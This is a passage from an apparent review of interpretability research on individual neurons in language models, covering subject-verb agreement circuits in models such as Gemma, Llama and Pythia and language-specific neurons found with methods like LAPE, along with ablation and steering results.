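This goes beyond what Antverg and Belinkov achieved by zeroing dimensions in BERT, and it shows that the model uses the selected units. It doesn't show that the units are specific to grammar, because they all have high attribution scores on many sentences and removing them could harm prediction in general. If the damaged model then produced punctuation or a common function word, that would also count as a change in part of speech. Random units are therefore an easy comparison. Units with equally high scores that failed the χ² test would be a harder one. Another useful test would be to disable only the verb units and check whether the model still predicts nouns.

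The part of speech becomes easier to read in later layers here, whereas Durrani and colleagues mostly found it in lower ones. The two results are compatible because a model receives the current word as input and can identify its part of speech early, but has to work out the next word over many layers.

The number of grammatical neurons may also differ between versions of a model. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) identifies feed-forward neurons that respond to whole phrases or sentences, so it concerns syntax rather than word classes. It found such neurons in all six models it tested, but their highest share was lower in the newer versions: Llama 3.1 had 4.5% where Llama 2 had 11%, and Gemma 2 had 22% where the first Gemma had 27%. The paper suggests that the newer models may have reassigned neurons to more complex tasks, but this is conjecture, since the counts don't measure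 what the other neurons do.

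## Neurons for subject-verb agreement

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, so "The key to the cabinet" continues with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The task suits interpretability research because the model's answer can be checked from a single token, and changing one word gives a minimal pair. It is difficult because the noun nearest to the verb is often not the subject. The model has to detect the subject's number, carry that information to the position where it predicts the verb, and use it to favor one verb form. Later methods have traced more of these steps than earlier ones.

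### Causal mediation in multilingual models

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of the effect of changing an input passes through a single unit. They took a prompt with a singular subject, such as "The doctor near the cars", and computed

y = p(plural verb) / p(singular verb)

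A model that gets the agreement right has a y below 1. They then took one unit's activation from a run on "The doctors near the cars" and inserted it into the run on the singular prompt. If y′ is the ratio after this swap, the unit's natural indirect effect (NIE) is the average over sentences of

(y′ − y) / y

This is activation patching with a different metric. The ratio of two next-token probabilities equals e raised to the difference between their logits, so a swap that shifts the logit difference by Δ gives an NIE of e^Δ − 1. A shift of 1 gives an NIE of about 1.7 and a shift of 3 gives about 19, so a few sentences with large shifts can dominate the average.

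The study covered English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, with up to 200 sentences per construction. Its main models were XGLM, which predicts the next token, and multilingual BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. Mueller and colleagues count 9,984 "neurons" in BERT. Durrani and colleagues gave the same total for the coordinates of BERT's layer outputs, so the neurons in this study appear to be those coordinates.

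In every language, the effects were distributed over the layers in one pattern when the subject and verb were adjacent and in another when other words separated them. In English, the 30 units with the largest effects still overlapped between constructions. Almost none of them were among the top units for frequent word pairs like "police officer" or plausible descriptions like "red apple", so they weren't simply units for predictable words.

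Whether the units also carried over to other languages depended on the model. In XGLM, the overlap between languages was statistically significant for every construction. In multilingual BERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences that separate subject and verb. Mueller and colleagues describe this as a difference between models that predict the next word and models that fill in gaps. But they tested only one multilingual model of each kind, so the cause could also be size or training data.

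### A leading neuron in Gemma 2B

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) traced the subject's grammatical number through Google's Gemma 2B, using sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. They patched one component at a time and found that this information reaches the final position mainly through a single attention head in layer 13. The feed-forward layers from 13 to 16 then produce most of the preference for one verb form, and the one in layer 13 contributes most.

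Within that layer, neuron 2069 has by far the largest influence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured it by direct logit attribution, which multiplies the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream by the difference between the two verbs' columns in the output matrix:

hᵢvᵢ · (u_right − u_wrong)

Here u is the column that turns the final vector into the logit of a verb. The product measures only the neuron's direct effect on that logit and leaves out its effects through later layers.

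Gemma's feed-forward layers are gated, so a neuron can have a large positive or negative activation. For neuron 2069, a positive activation promotes "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes "is", "has" and "was". The sign comes from the attention head, whose output multiplied by the neuron's input weights is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones.

The same head and neuron also matter in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the head's output on English sentences varies most along a direction that separates singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made the model prefer singular verbs. The later Gemma 2 2B has an equivalent head in a different position. Steering that head with its English direction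 flipped the Spanish prediction for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones.

This is better evidence for a shared direction than for a neuron that handles grammatical number in every language. When its activation is negative, neuron 2069 promotes words including the Italian plural verb "sembrano" and the Spanish plural verb "continúan". But layer 17 contributed notably more in Spanish than in English. One neuron contributes the most within its layer, but three other feed-forward layers also contribute, so it is only part of the mechanism.

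### Measuring a whole circuit

Arora and colleagues searched every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to find how many neurons are needed to account for subject-verb agreement. Their benchmark has four constructions.

| Construction | Original input | Paired input |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
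| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

For each construction, they ranked the neurons by attribution score on 300 pairs and tested the ranking on 40 held-out pairs. They took the k highest-ranked neurons as the circuit and tested it with mean ablation, for many values of k.

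They judged a circuit by two numbers. The first is faithfulness, the share of the neurons' effect on the logit difference m that remains when they ablate all neurons outside the circuit. The second, completeness, is the share that remains when they ablate only the circuit:

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_rest is the value of m without the circuit, m_none is its value without any of the candidate neurons, and m_full is its value in the intact model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

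Both faithfulness and completeness are necessary because a model can have backup neurons outside the circuit. Suppose m is 5 in the intact model and 1 with all neurons ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. But if removing the circuit still leaves m at 3, its completeness is only 2/4, or 0.5, because the other neurons can produce half of the behaviour without it. The attention heads keep running in both tests, so even a circuit with a perfect score accounts only for what the neurons contribute and leaves out the heads that move information between words.

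### Relevance patching

Integrated gradients, the method tried first, needs several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally, then computes the gradient while holding certain parts of each nonlinear operation constant at their values from that run.

| Operation | Formula | Part held constant |
|---|---|---|
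| Normalisation | x / √(ε + average of x²) | the denominator |
| SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama's gates | x × σ(x) | σ(x) |
| Attention | Σ Aₖvₖ | the attention weights Aₖ |

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The SiLU row shows why this helps. SiLU reaches its lowest point, −0.28, at an input of about −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero and everything that produced the input gets a score of zero. Holding σ(x) at 0.22 makes the slope 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives −0.28, SiLU's actual output.

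RelP needs one more rule for gated layers because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If the gate is 2 and the linear input is 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever it passes through such a product. Otherwise, a path's score would double at every gated layer.

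To score a neuron, RelP multiplies the gradient from this linearised model by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two inputs, as attribution patching does with the ordinary gradient. Because the linearised model holds the attention weights constant, a neuron's score leaves out its effect on which words later heads attend to. Arora and colleagues used the linearised model only to rank neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model.

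RelP found better neuron circuits than integrated gradients did with ten backward passes. Its advantage was less clear for larger components. On a benchmark whose components are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, RelP and one form of ordinary attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

### How small the circuits are

With RelP, about 200 of the 458,752 neurons in the model's 32 layers were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four constructions. The roughly hundredfold advantage of neurons over coordinates of the feed-forward output also appeared in Gemma 2 2B. The advantage is partly due to neurons having more extreme scores than the output coordinates, so a few of them add up to a large effect. The top neurons are also spread across the model's layers, whereas nearly all the top output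 coordinates are in the last two.

A neuron that is in the circuit at two words counts twice toward the 200. In a larger circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears three times, on "secretaries", "near" and "cars". On the first two words, most of the important neurons are in middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. On "cars", where the model must predict the verb, they are mostly in the last layers and relate to the verb form.

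Some of these neurons are easy to interpret. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages. The neuron with the highest score, 11158 in layer 30, is harder to interpret. Its activation is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues selected connections as well as neurons, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

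### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

The small circuits are relevant to a wider dispute about whether to analyze models in terms of neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Earlier work found much smaller circuits with these features than with neurons, but the neurons in that comparison were coordinates of the feed-forward output, the weaker choice.

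Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with hidden units, using published autoencoders with eight times as many features as the layer output has coordinates. Under integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits. Under RelP, the difference disappeared for features trained on the feed-forward output. In Gemma 2, neurons were competitive with autoencoders of two sizes.

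If anything, the comparison favoured the autoencoders. They reproduce the original activations imperfectly, and Arora and colleagues let circuits include the leftover error as a separate component, even though it contains everything the features failed to capture. Neurons have no such error and require no extra training.

Circuits of the same size may not be equally easy to understand, however. An automatic description links positive activations of neuron 12056 in layer 19 to the Portuguese word "podem". Arora and colleagues noticed only by reading examples that its negative activations occur on plural subjects in English, which is presumably why the neuron matters for subject-verb agreement. Their results remove one argument for autoencoders, that small circuits require them, but don't show whether neurons or autoencoder features are easier for people to understand.

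### From a city to a state to a capital

The same method works on a task that requires a chain of facts. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An earlier study had found groups of trained features for these steps in a different model. Arora and colleagues looked for the corresponding neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

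There was no paired input this time, so they took the sum of the five highest logits as m. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset, then kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of m. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with informative automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

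They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, could switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state in most of the 50 questions.

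The single-neuron result is the best supported because it holds across many questions. The six groups come from one question, and Arora and colleagues chose the neurons in each group based on the neurons' descriptions, with the earlier study's categories in mind. The groups include 23 of the 257 high-scoring neurons, so we don't yet know what the other 234 contribute.

### An 18-neuron circuit and how it formed

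*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, October 2026) reports an even smaller circuit for agreement in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model whose developers also published copies saved during training. The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, each with a recognisable role.

Ten of the neurons act on the subject, in layers 1 to 12. They detect plural nouns and respond to singular nouns much as they do to words that aren't nouns. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and other words. A head in layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number to the final position. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output accounts for its whole effect, much as in Gemma. The other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, adjust the verb form. Three strengthen the model's preference for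 the right verb, and five weaken it. Ablating those five together made the preference 25% stronger.

Yao and colleagues define sufficiency differently from the tests described so far. Instead of removing everything outside the circuit, they insert the circuit's activations from the paired sentence and measure how far the answer moves:

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_pair)

G is the log-probability of the original sentence's verb minus that of the other verb, averaged over sentences. G_pair is the same difference when the model reads the paired sentence. In sentences like "The guard near the doctors", G was 3.48 and G_pair was −3.48. Swapping the circuit's activations brought the difference to −2.29, so the circuit's sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Replacing its activations with averages lowered G to 0.76, so its necessity was 78%.

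These values are close to the 88% and 83% for the entire region they searched, which contains more than 6,000 times as many neurons. That region excludes the first feed-forward layer, because ablating it damaged predictions in general. It also excludes the neurons on the preposition, although these carry some information about number. Yao and colleagues started from 21 candidates, most found with RelP and a few picked by hand, and removed three. They present the result as one main route through the model rather than the complete mechanism.

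The saved copies show that this circuit took shape long after the model had learned the task. By step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b chose the right verb in both sentences of 99% of pairs. The table shows how the number of neurons on the subject needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency changed during training. It also shows the lower of these two scores for each of two attention heads.

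| Training step | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on the subject | 555 | 83 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| Head 7 in layer 15 | 49% | 51% | 43% | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Head 7 in layer 13 | under 4% | 12% | 22% | 41% | 55% | 67% |

The neurons were more stable than the path through which they acted. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 had been in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end. But many of them first acted through the head in layer 15 and later through the one in layer 13.

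Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m with different random seeds showed the same trend, but their outcomes varied. The sets began with 345 to 766 neurons and, in the eight runs without major training problems, ended with 6 to 58. The other two runs had sudden setbacks in training, and their sets grew again at those points. The leading attention head changed in six of the ten runs.

A list of agreement neurons is therefore specific to a particular training run and, especially early in training, to a particular point in that run. The list can change a lot with little change in accuracy. In Pythia-1b, accuracy fell from 99% to 95% while the number of neurons dropped from 555 to 31.

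### Other kinds of agreement and other languages

English has other kinds of agreement besides subject-verb agreement, as in "these books" rather than "this books", and "the girl saw herself" rather than "himself". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compares 67 grammatical phenomena in English across seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The units in this paper are coordinates of the residual stream.

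For each phenomenon, they used 1,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. They recorded the size of each unit's activation on the last token, compared the two groups with a t-test, and selected the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the grammatical sentences relative to the ungrammatical ones. To check that the selection was stable, they repeated it on each half of the pairs. The two resulting sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When the sentences were labeled arbitrarily, the overlap was about 1%.

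Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on held-out pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B, so the selected units aren't equally important in every model.

Phenomena involving agreement shared the most units. Pairs of subject-verb agreement tests shared 40% of their units on average, and pairs of determiner-noun agreement tests shared 69%. Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena. No unit was selected for all 67 phenomena in any model, which is evidence against a general set of grammar units.

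Some of the units shared between types of agreement may respond to any unexpected word. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that distinguished these sentences from the originals had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, only a little below the lowest overlap between two types of agreement. The test also uses finished sentences, so it finds units that respond to an error, and these could differ from the neurons that determine which verb form the model predicts.

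The experiments on other languages used Gemma 3. On average, the agreement units for Russian overlapped with those for English by 10%, and the ones for Chinese by 2%. In a larger comparison limited to subject-verb agreement, the overlap ranged from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Across 57 languages with complete grammatical data, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units. Languages with similar grammar often also share words, endings and a script, so the correlation alone doesn't show which of these similarities explains the shared units. Still, it fits the results for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, and it suggests that comparing two related European languages is an easy test of whether a mechanism is universal.

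### Template sentences and circuit size

Most of the evidence on agreement comes from templated sentences, which probably make circuits look smaller than they are. In a template like "The secretaries near the cars", the subject is always the second word. When an experimenter replaces a neuron's activation with its average over such sentences, the average still reflects that the second word is a subject and that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the choice between singular and plural. In ordinary text the model also has to identify which noun is the subject, and the circuit would have to include the neurons that do this. Paired inputs add to the problem because the ranking ignores neurons that are equally active on both inputs in a pair.

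Arora and colleagues answered part of this objection by ranking the neurons again without the paired sentences, measuring each activation from zero instead. Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other representations, and RelP still needed fewer of them than integrated gradients. The same held when they set ablated neurons to zero, which removes the information that averages preserve. The experiment shows that the advantage of neurons doesn't come from the pairing. How many neurons agreement takes in ordinary text remains uncertain, because the sentences came from the same templates and the score was still the difference between the two verb forms. The comparison with output coordinates is more reliable than the figure of 200, since both kinds of unit were tested on the same sentences.

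Yao and colleagues tested templates more directly. They took the circuit they had found with one template and measured it on other sentences.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template: The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

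The neurons also worked with 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%), so their effect doesn't depend on the particular words used to find them. Most of the 80 Wikipedia sentences are close to the original template, because they begin with a noun, a preposition and another noun, as in "The origins of Imagism are".

Sufficiency fell further, to 42%, when Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb in the template, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model itself still handled these sentences well. The researchers suspect that the neurons in the last layers work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. If so, a circuit that also covers verbs after adverbs would need additional neurons, which they could not have found using the original sentences alone.

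## Neurons for particular languages in multilingual models

Researchers have also looked for neurons specific to one language, such as French or Japanese. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English, yet the model can answer questions in many other languages. A small set of neurons for each language could help explain this. If a model had Urdu neurons, researchers could also try to improve its Urdu by adjusting them.

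Calling a neuron "language-specific" can mean that it fires mainly on text in one language, that it influences which language the model writes in, or that the model's competence in the language depends on it. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others.

### Language activation probability entropy

The usual way to find these neurons is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and recorded each neuron's firing rate pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which it fires. They then divided each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates and computed the entropy of the result:

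qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Spanish tokens, 2% of Chinese tokens and 2% of Japanese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum gives 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125, which have an entropy of about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that fires equally often in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Low entropy therefore means that a neuron fires mostly in a few languages.

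Entropy doesn't depend on how often the neuron fires overall. Rates of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also give an entropy of 0.28, but a neuron with these rates almost never fires. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and to exclude neurons that rarely fire, they also required a minimum firing rate in at least one language. They set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

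A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it exceeds the minimum, so it can belong to several, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. In Llama 2 70B, LAPE selected about 23,000 neurons across seven languages. Each neuron belonged to 1.5 languages on average, and Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons. English had only 836 neurons, while every other language had between 4,980 and 6,154. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer specific neurons for its dominant language. But LAPE would also miss any English neurons that the model uses when it processes other languages.

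The selection also depends on which languages the experimenter includes. If the Spanish neuron in the example also fires on 60% of Portuguese tokens, adding Portuguese to the comparison raises the neuron's entropy from 0.28 to 0.84. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds. In gated models such as Llama, Tang and colleagues count a neuron as firing when its gate is positive, whatever the sign of its linear input, so LAPE would miss a neuron that fires equally often in French and German but pushes the output in opposite directions in the two languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the more cautious term "language-associated" for units with low entropy.

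### Where the neurons are

In Llama 2 70B, most of the selected neurons are near the two ends of the model. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers convert different languages into a shared representation and the last ones convert it back into words of a particular language.

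Language-specific neurons aren't concentrated in the first layers of every model. BLOOM, which had more balanced training data, had none in its first four layers. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B with the same seven languages. Counting a neuron once for each of its languages, they found 39 in the first layer, compared with 1,144 in that layer of Llama 2 7B. In both BLOOM and Llama 3.1, most language-specific neurons were in the later layers.

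### Switching the neurons off

Tang and colleagues set the neurons for one language at a time to zero and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token more probability. Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they switched off, and the pattern also appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. Selecting neurons by the entropy of their average activations gave a less clear pattern; for example, switching off the Indonesian neurons found this way also raised perplexity in Spanish. Even with LAPE, related languages affected each other, and perplexity in Spanish rose as the researchers switched off more French neurons.

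They then asked Llama 2 70B open-ended questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons switched off | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
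| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Vietnamese | 3.19 | 2.49 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.21 | 2.84 |

Switching off a language's own neurons lowered its grade by 1.39 points on average, while switching off another language's neurons lowered it by 0.63. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference on average. The neurons are necessary for good answers, but only partly specific to one language. For example, switching off the Spanish neurons harmed French nearly as much as switching off the French ones.

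Some of these neurons may relate more to a script than to a language. In one example, the model without its neurons for Simplified Chinese could still produce Chinese sentences, but it answered a question about climbing Mount Everest in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English.

### Changing the output language

Llama 2 sometimes answers in English when the question is in another language. To correct this, Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average in that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 70% to 96%, averaged over six languages, and from 40% to 99% in Indonesian. The content of the answers improved much less. Its average grade rose from 3.79 to 3.95, and in Vietnamese the grade fell slightly.

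Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, extended the test to 18 languages and to models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families. They gave the smaller models factual statements with the answer missing and compared the log-probabilities of the answer in the target language and in the original language. An intervention counted as a success if it raised the log-probability of the target-language answer relative to that of the original-language answer. Setting each target-language neuron to the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in that language succeeded in 92% of cases. This measure is lenient because an intervention can succeed without making the target-language answer the more likely one.

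They also found that setting a language's neurons to zero doesn't always suppress that language. On Indonesian statements, zeroing the English neurons favoured the English answer in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, while zeroing the Tamil neurons never favoured the Tamil answer. One possible reason is that many activations are normally negative, so setting them to zero raises them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations that Mondal and colleagues recorded averaged about −0.26.

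### Whether language neurons improve task performance

If language neurons gave a model its ability in a language, changing them might help it apply skills learned in one language to another. Mondal and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in other languages. During testing, they set each of the target language's neurons to zero or to its average, 90th percentile or 10th percentile value on Wikipedia text in that language.

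In the XNLI task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 with neurons selected by LAPE. The XNLI figures are accuracies, and the XQuAD figures are the percentages of answers that match the reference exactly.

| Task and language | No change | Average | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
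|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |

No intervention helped consistently. The largest gains were 0.4 points on XNLI and two points on XQuAD, and some losses were severe. Mistral Nemo showed a similar pattern. Mondal and colleagues also tried a second way of selecting neurons, which counts how often an activation exceeds a high percentile instead of zero. It picked largely different neurons, and intervening on these didn't help consistently either.

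Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, and that setting them to a fixed value overwrites information they also carry about the task. That may be true, but a fixed value would also overwrite what a neuron specific to Chinese encodes about individual words, so the losses don't show that the neurons have a second function.

They also conclude that setting the neurons to zero raises perplexity but does little harm to task performance. The table supports this for XNLI, where the model only has to choose one of three labels. On XQuAD, however, zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered Llama 3.1's score by between 9 and 23 points, and Mistral Nemo's score in Vietnamese from 39 to 13. These results suggest that the neurons contribute to answering questions in a language, although a comparison with random neurons would strengthen the evidence. The neurons may be necessary for a task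 even if amplifying them doesn't improve performance.

They also fine-tuned the language neurons with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trainable product of two small matrices to a weight matrix. They restricted the changes in the feed-forward layers to the neurons for English, the target language or both. Accuracy on XNLI stayed within half a point of the original in every case. Training random neurons in Llama 3.1 gave nearly identical results (80.1% in Vietnamese, 74.8% in Hindi and 69.8% in Urdu).

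This test is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers also trained the attention layers and the part of the model that outputs the label, which could have been enough to learn the task. The training text was also in English. Neurons selected for Vietnamese or Urdu rarely fire on English text, so they probably received little training signal.

Rahmanisa and colleagues reported better results from amplifying a language's own neurons, with gains of up to 10% for some languages. But across three tasks and six models, average accuracy changed by only −0.8 to +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons usually reduced performance, by as much as 7.2 points on average in one case. Their results on transfer between languages therefore largely agree with those of Mondal and colleagues.

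### Overlapping neurons as a guide to prompts

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, asked whether neurons that languages share might be more useful than language-specific ones. They used the shared neurons to choose a third language, called a bridge, to mention in the prompt, and left the neurons themselves unchanged. When they asked Llama 3 8B to translate words from Arabic to Hebrew, naming English as a bridge raised accuracy from 47.0% to 64.5%.

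To choose a bridge, they took the neurons that fire most often in each language and found those shared by the source and target languages. They recorded the activations of these shared neurons while the model translated 100 word pairs in both directions. For each candidate bridge, they measured how strongly these activations depended statistically on those of the candidate's own neurons, averaged over the middle layers. They chose the candidate with the highest score.

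Across 15 language pairs, this improved word translation by an average of 6.02% and reading comprehension by 5.25% over a prompt without examples or a bridge. These gains don't contradict the results of Mondal and colleagues, because the method changes the prompt. Much of the benefit may come from mentioning any well-supported language. The bridge was English for nine of the 15 pairs in Llama 3 and seven in Mistral, so the relevant comparison is with always using English.

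### Transfer neurons

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, selected neurons by their effect on the residual stream. They propose that Type-1 transfer neurons move a sentence's representation from a region specific to its language to a shared region, where the model processes its meaning, and that Type-2 transfer neurons move it back. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, each with 32 layers, on Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

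To score a neuron, they took the residual stream r just before the feed-forward layer and measured how much closer the neuron's output brings it to a target point C:

score = average of [cos(r + hᵢvᵢ, C) − cos(r, C)]

where cos is the cosine similarity and the average runs over sentences in the language. For Type-1 neurons, which they looked for in layers 1 to 20, C is the average representation of English sentences and their translations. For Type-2 neurons, in layers 21 to 32, C is the average for the language itself. They kept the 1,000 neurons of each type with the highest scores, about 0.2% of the total.

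After they switched off the Type-1 neurons, the representations of English sentences were hardly closer to those of their translations than to those of unrelated sentences, especially for Japanese and Korean. Some effect on the representations is unsurprising, since the score selects neurons that move them, so the effect on answers to factual questions is more independent evidence. The table covers questions that Llama 3 8B answered reasonably well before any neurons were switched off. Answers are graded by word overlap with the correct answer (F1, where 1 is perfect).

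| | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Change without Type-1 neurons | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Change without random neurons | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The Type-1 neurons clearly matter for answering questions, but the differences between languages don't fit the hypothesis very well. Dutch and Italian lost the most, even though their representations are close to English ones from the start, which should mean they need less transfer. The Dutch and Italian sets were also very similar, with an overlap of 0.75 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Their Type-1 neurons may be neurons the model needs for many languages, including English.

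Type-2 neurons are more like the ones LAPE finds. They are mostly in the final layer, and their activations are more closely associated with a particular language. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies are Type-2 neurons. If so, those neurons would mainly convert what the model has already computed into a particular language, which would explain why raising their activations reliably changes the output language but helps little with reasoning.

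### Language neurons compared with directions

Steering individual neurons and adding a vector to the residual stream can both change a model's output language. Raising the activations of several neurons by Δhᵢ is equivalent to adding the vector ΣΔhᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. A freely chosen vector can also capture what attention heads and other neurons contribute.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares the two approaches on 70 questions in 32 languages. Every question appears in every language, and the model has to answer in a given target language. The steering score combines the share F of answers in the target language with their relevance R, as judged by another model, Qwen3-8B:

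score = 2FR / (F + R)

Like the F1 score, this is low if either part is low. The neuron method raises the activations of the target language's LAPE neurons and can also switch off those of other languages. DiffMean subtracts the average residual stream for the original language from the average for the target language and adds the resulting direction at one layer. The benchmark also tests ordinary instructions, such as "Respond in German", and a direction taken from the weights of a linear probe.

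| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
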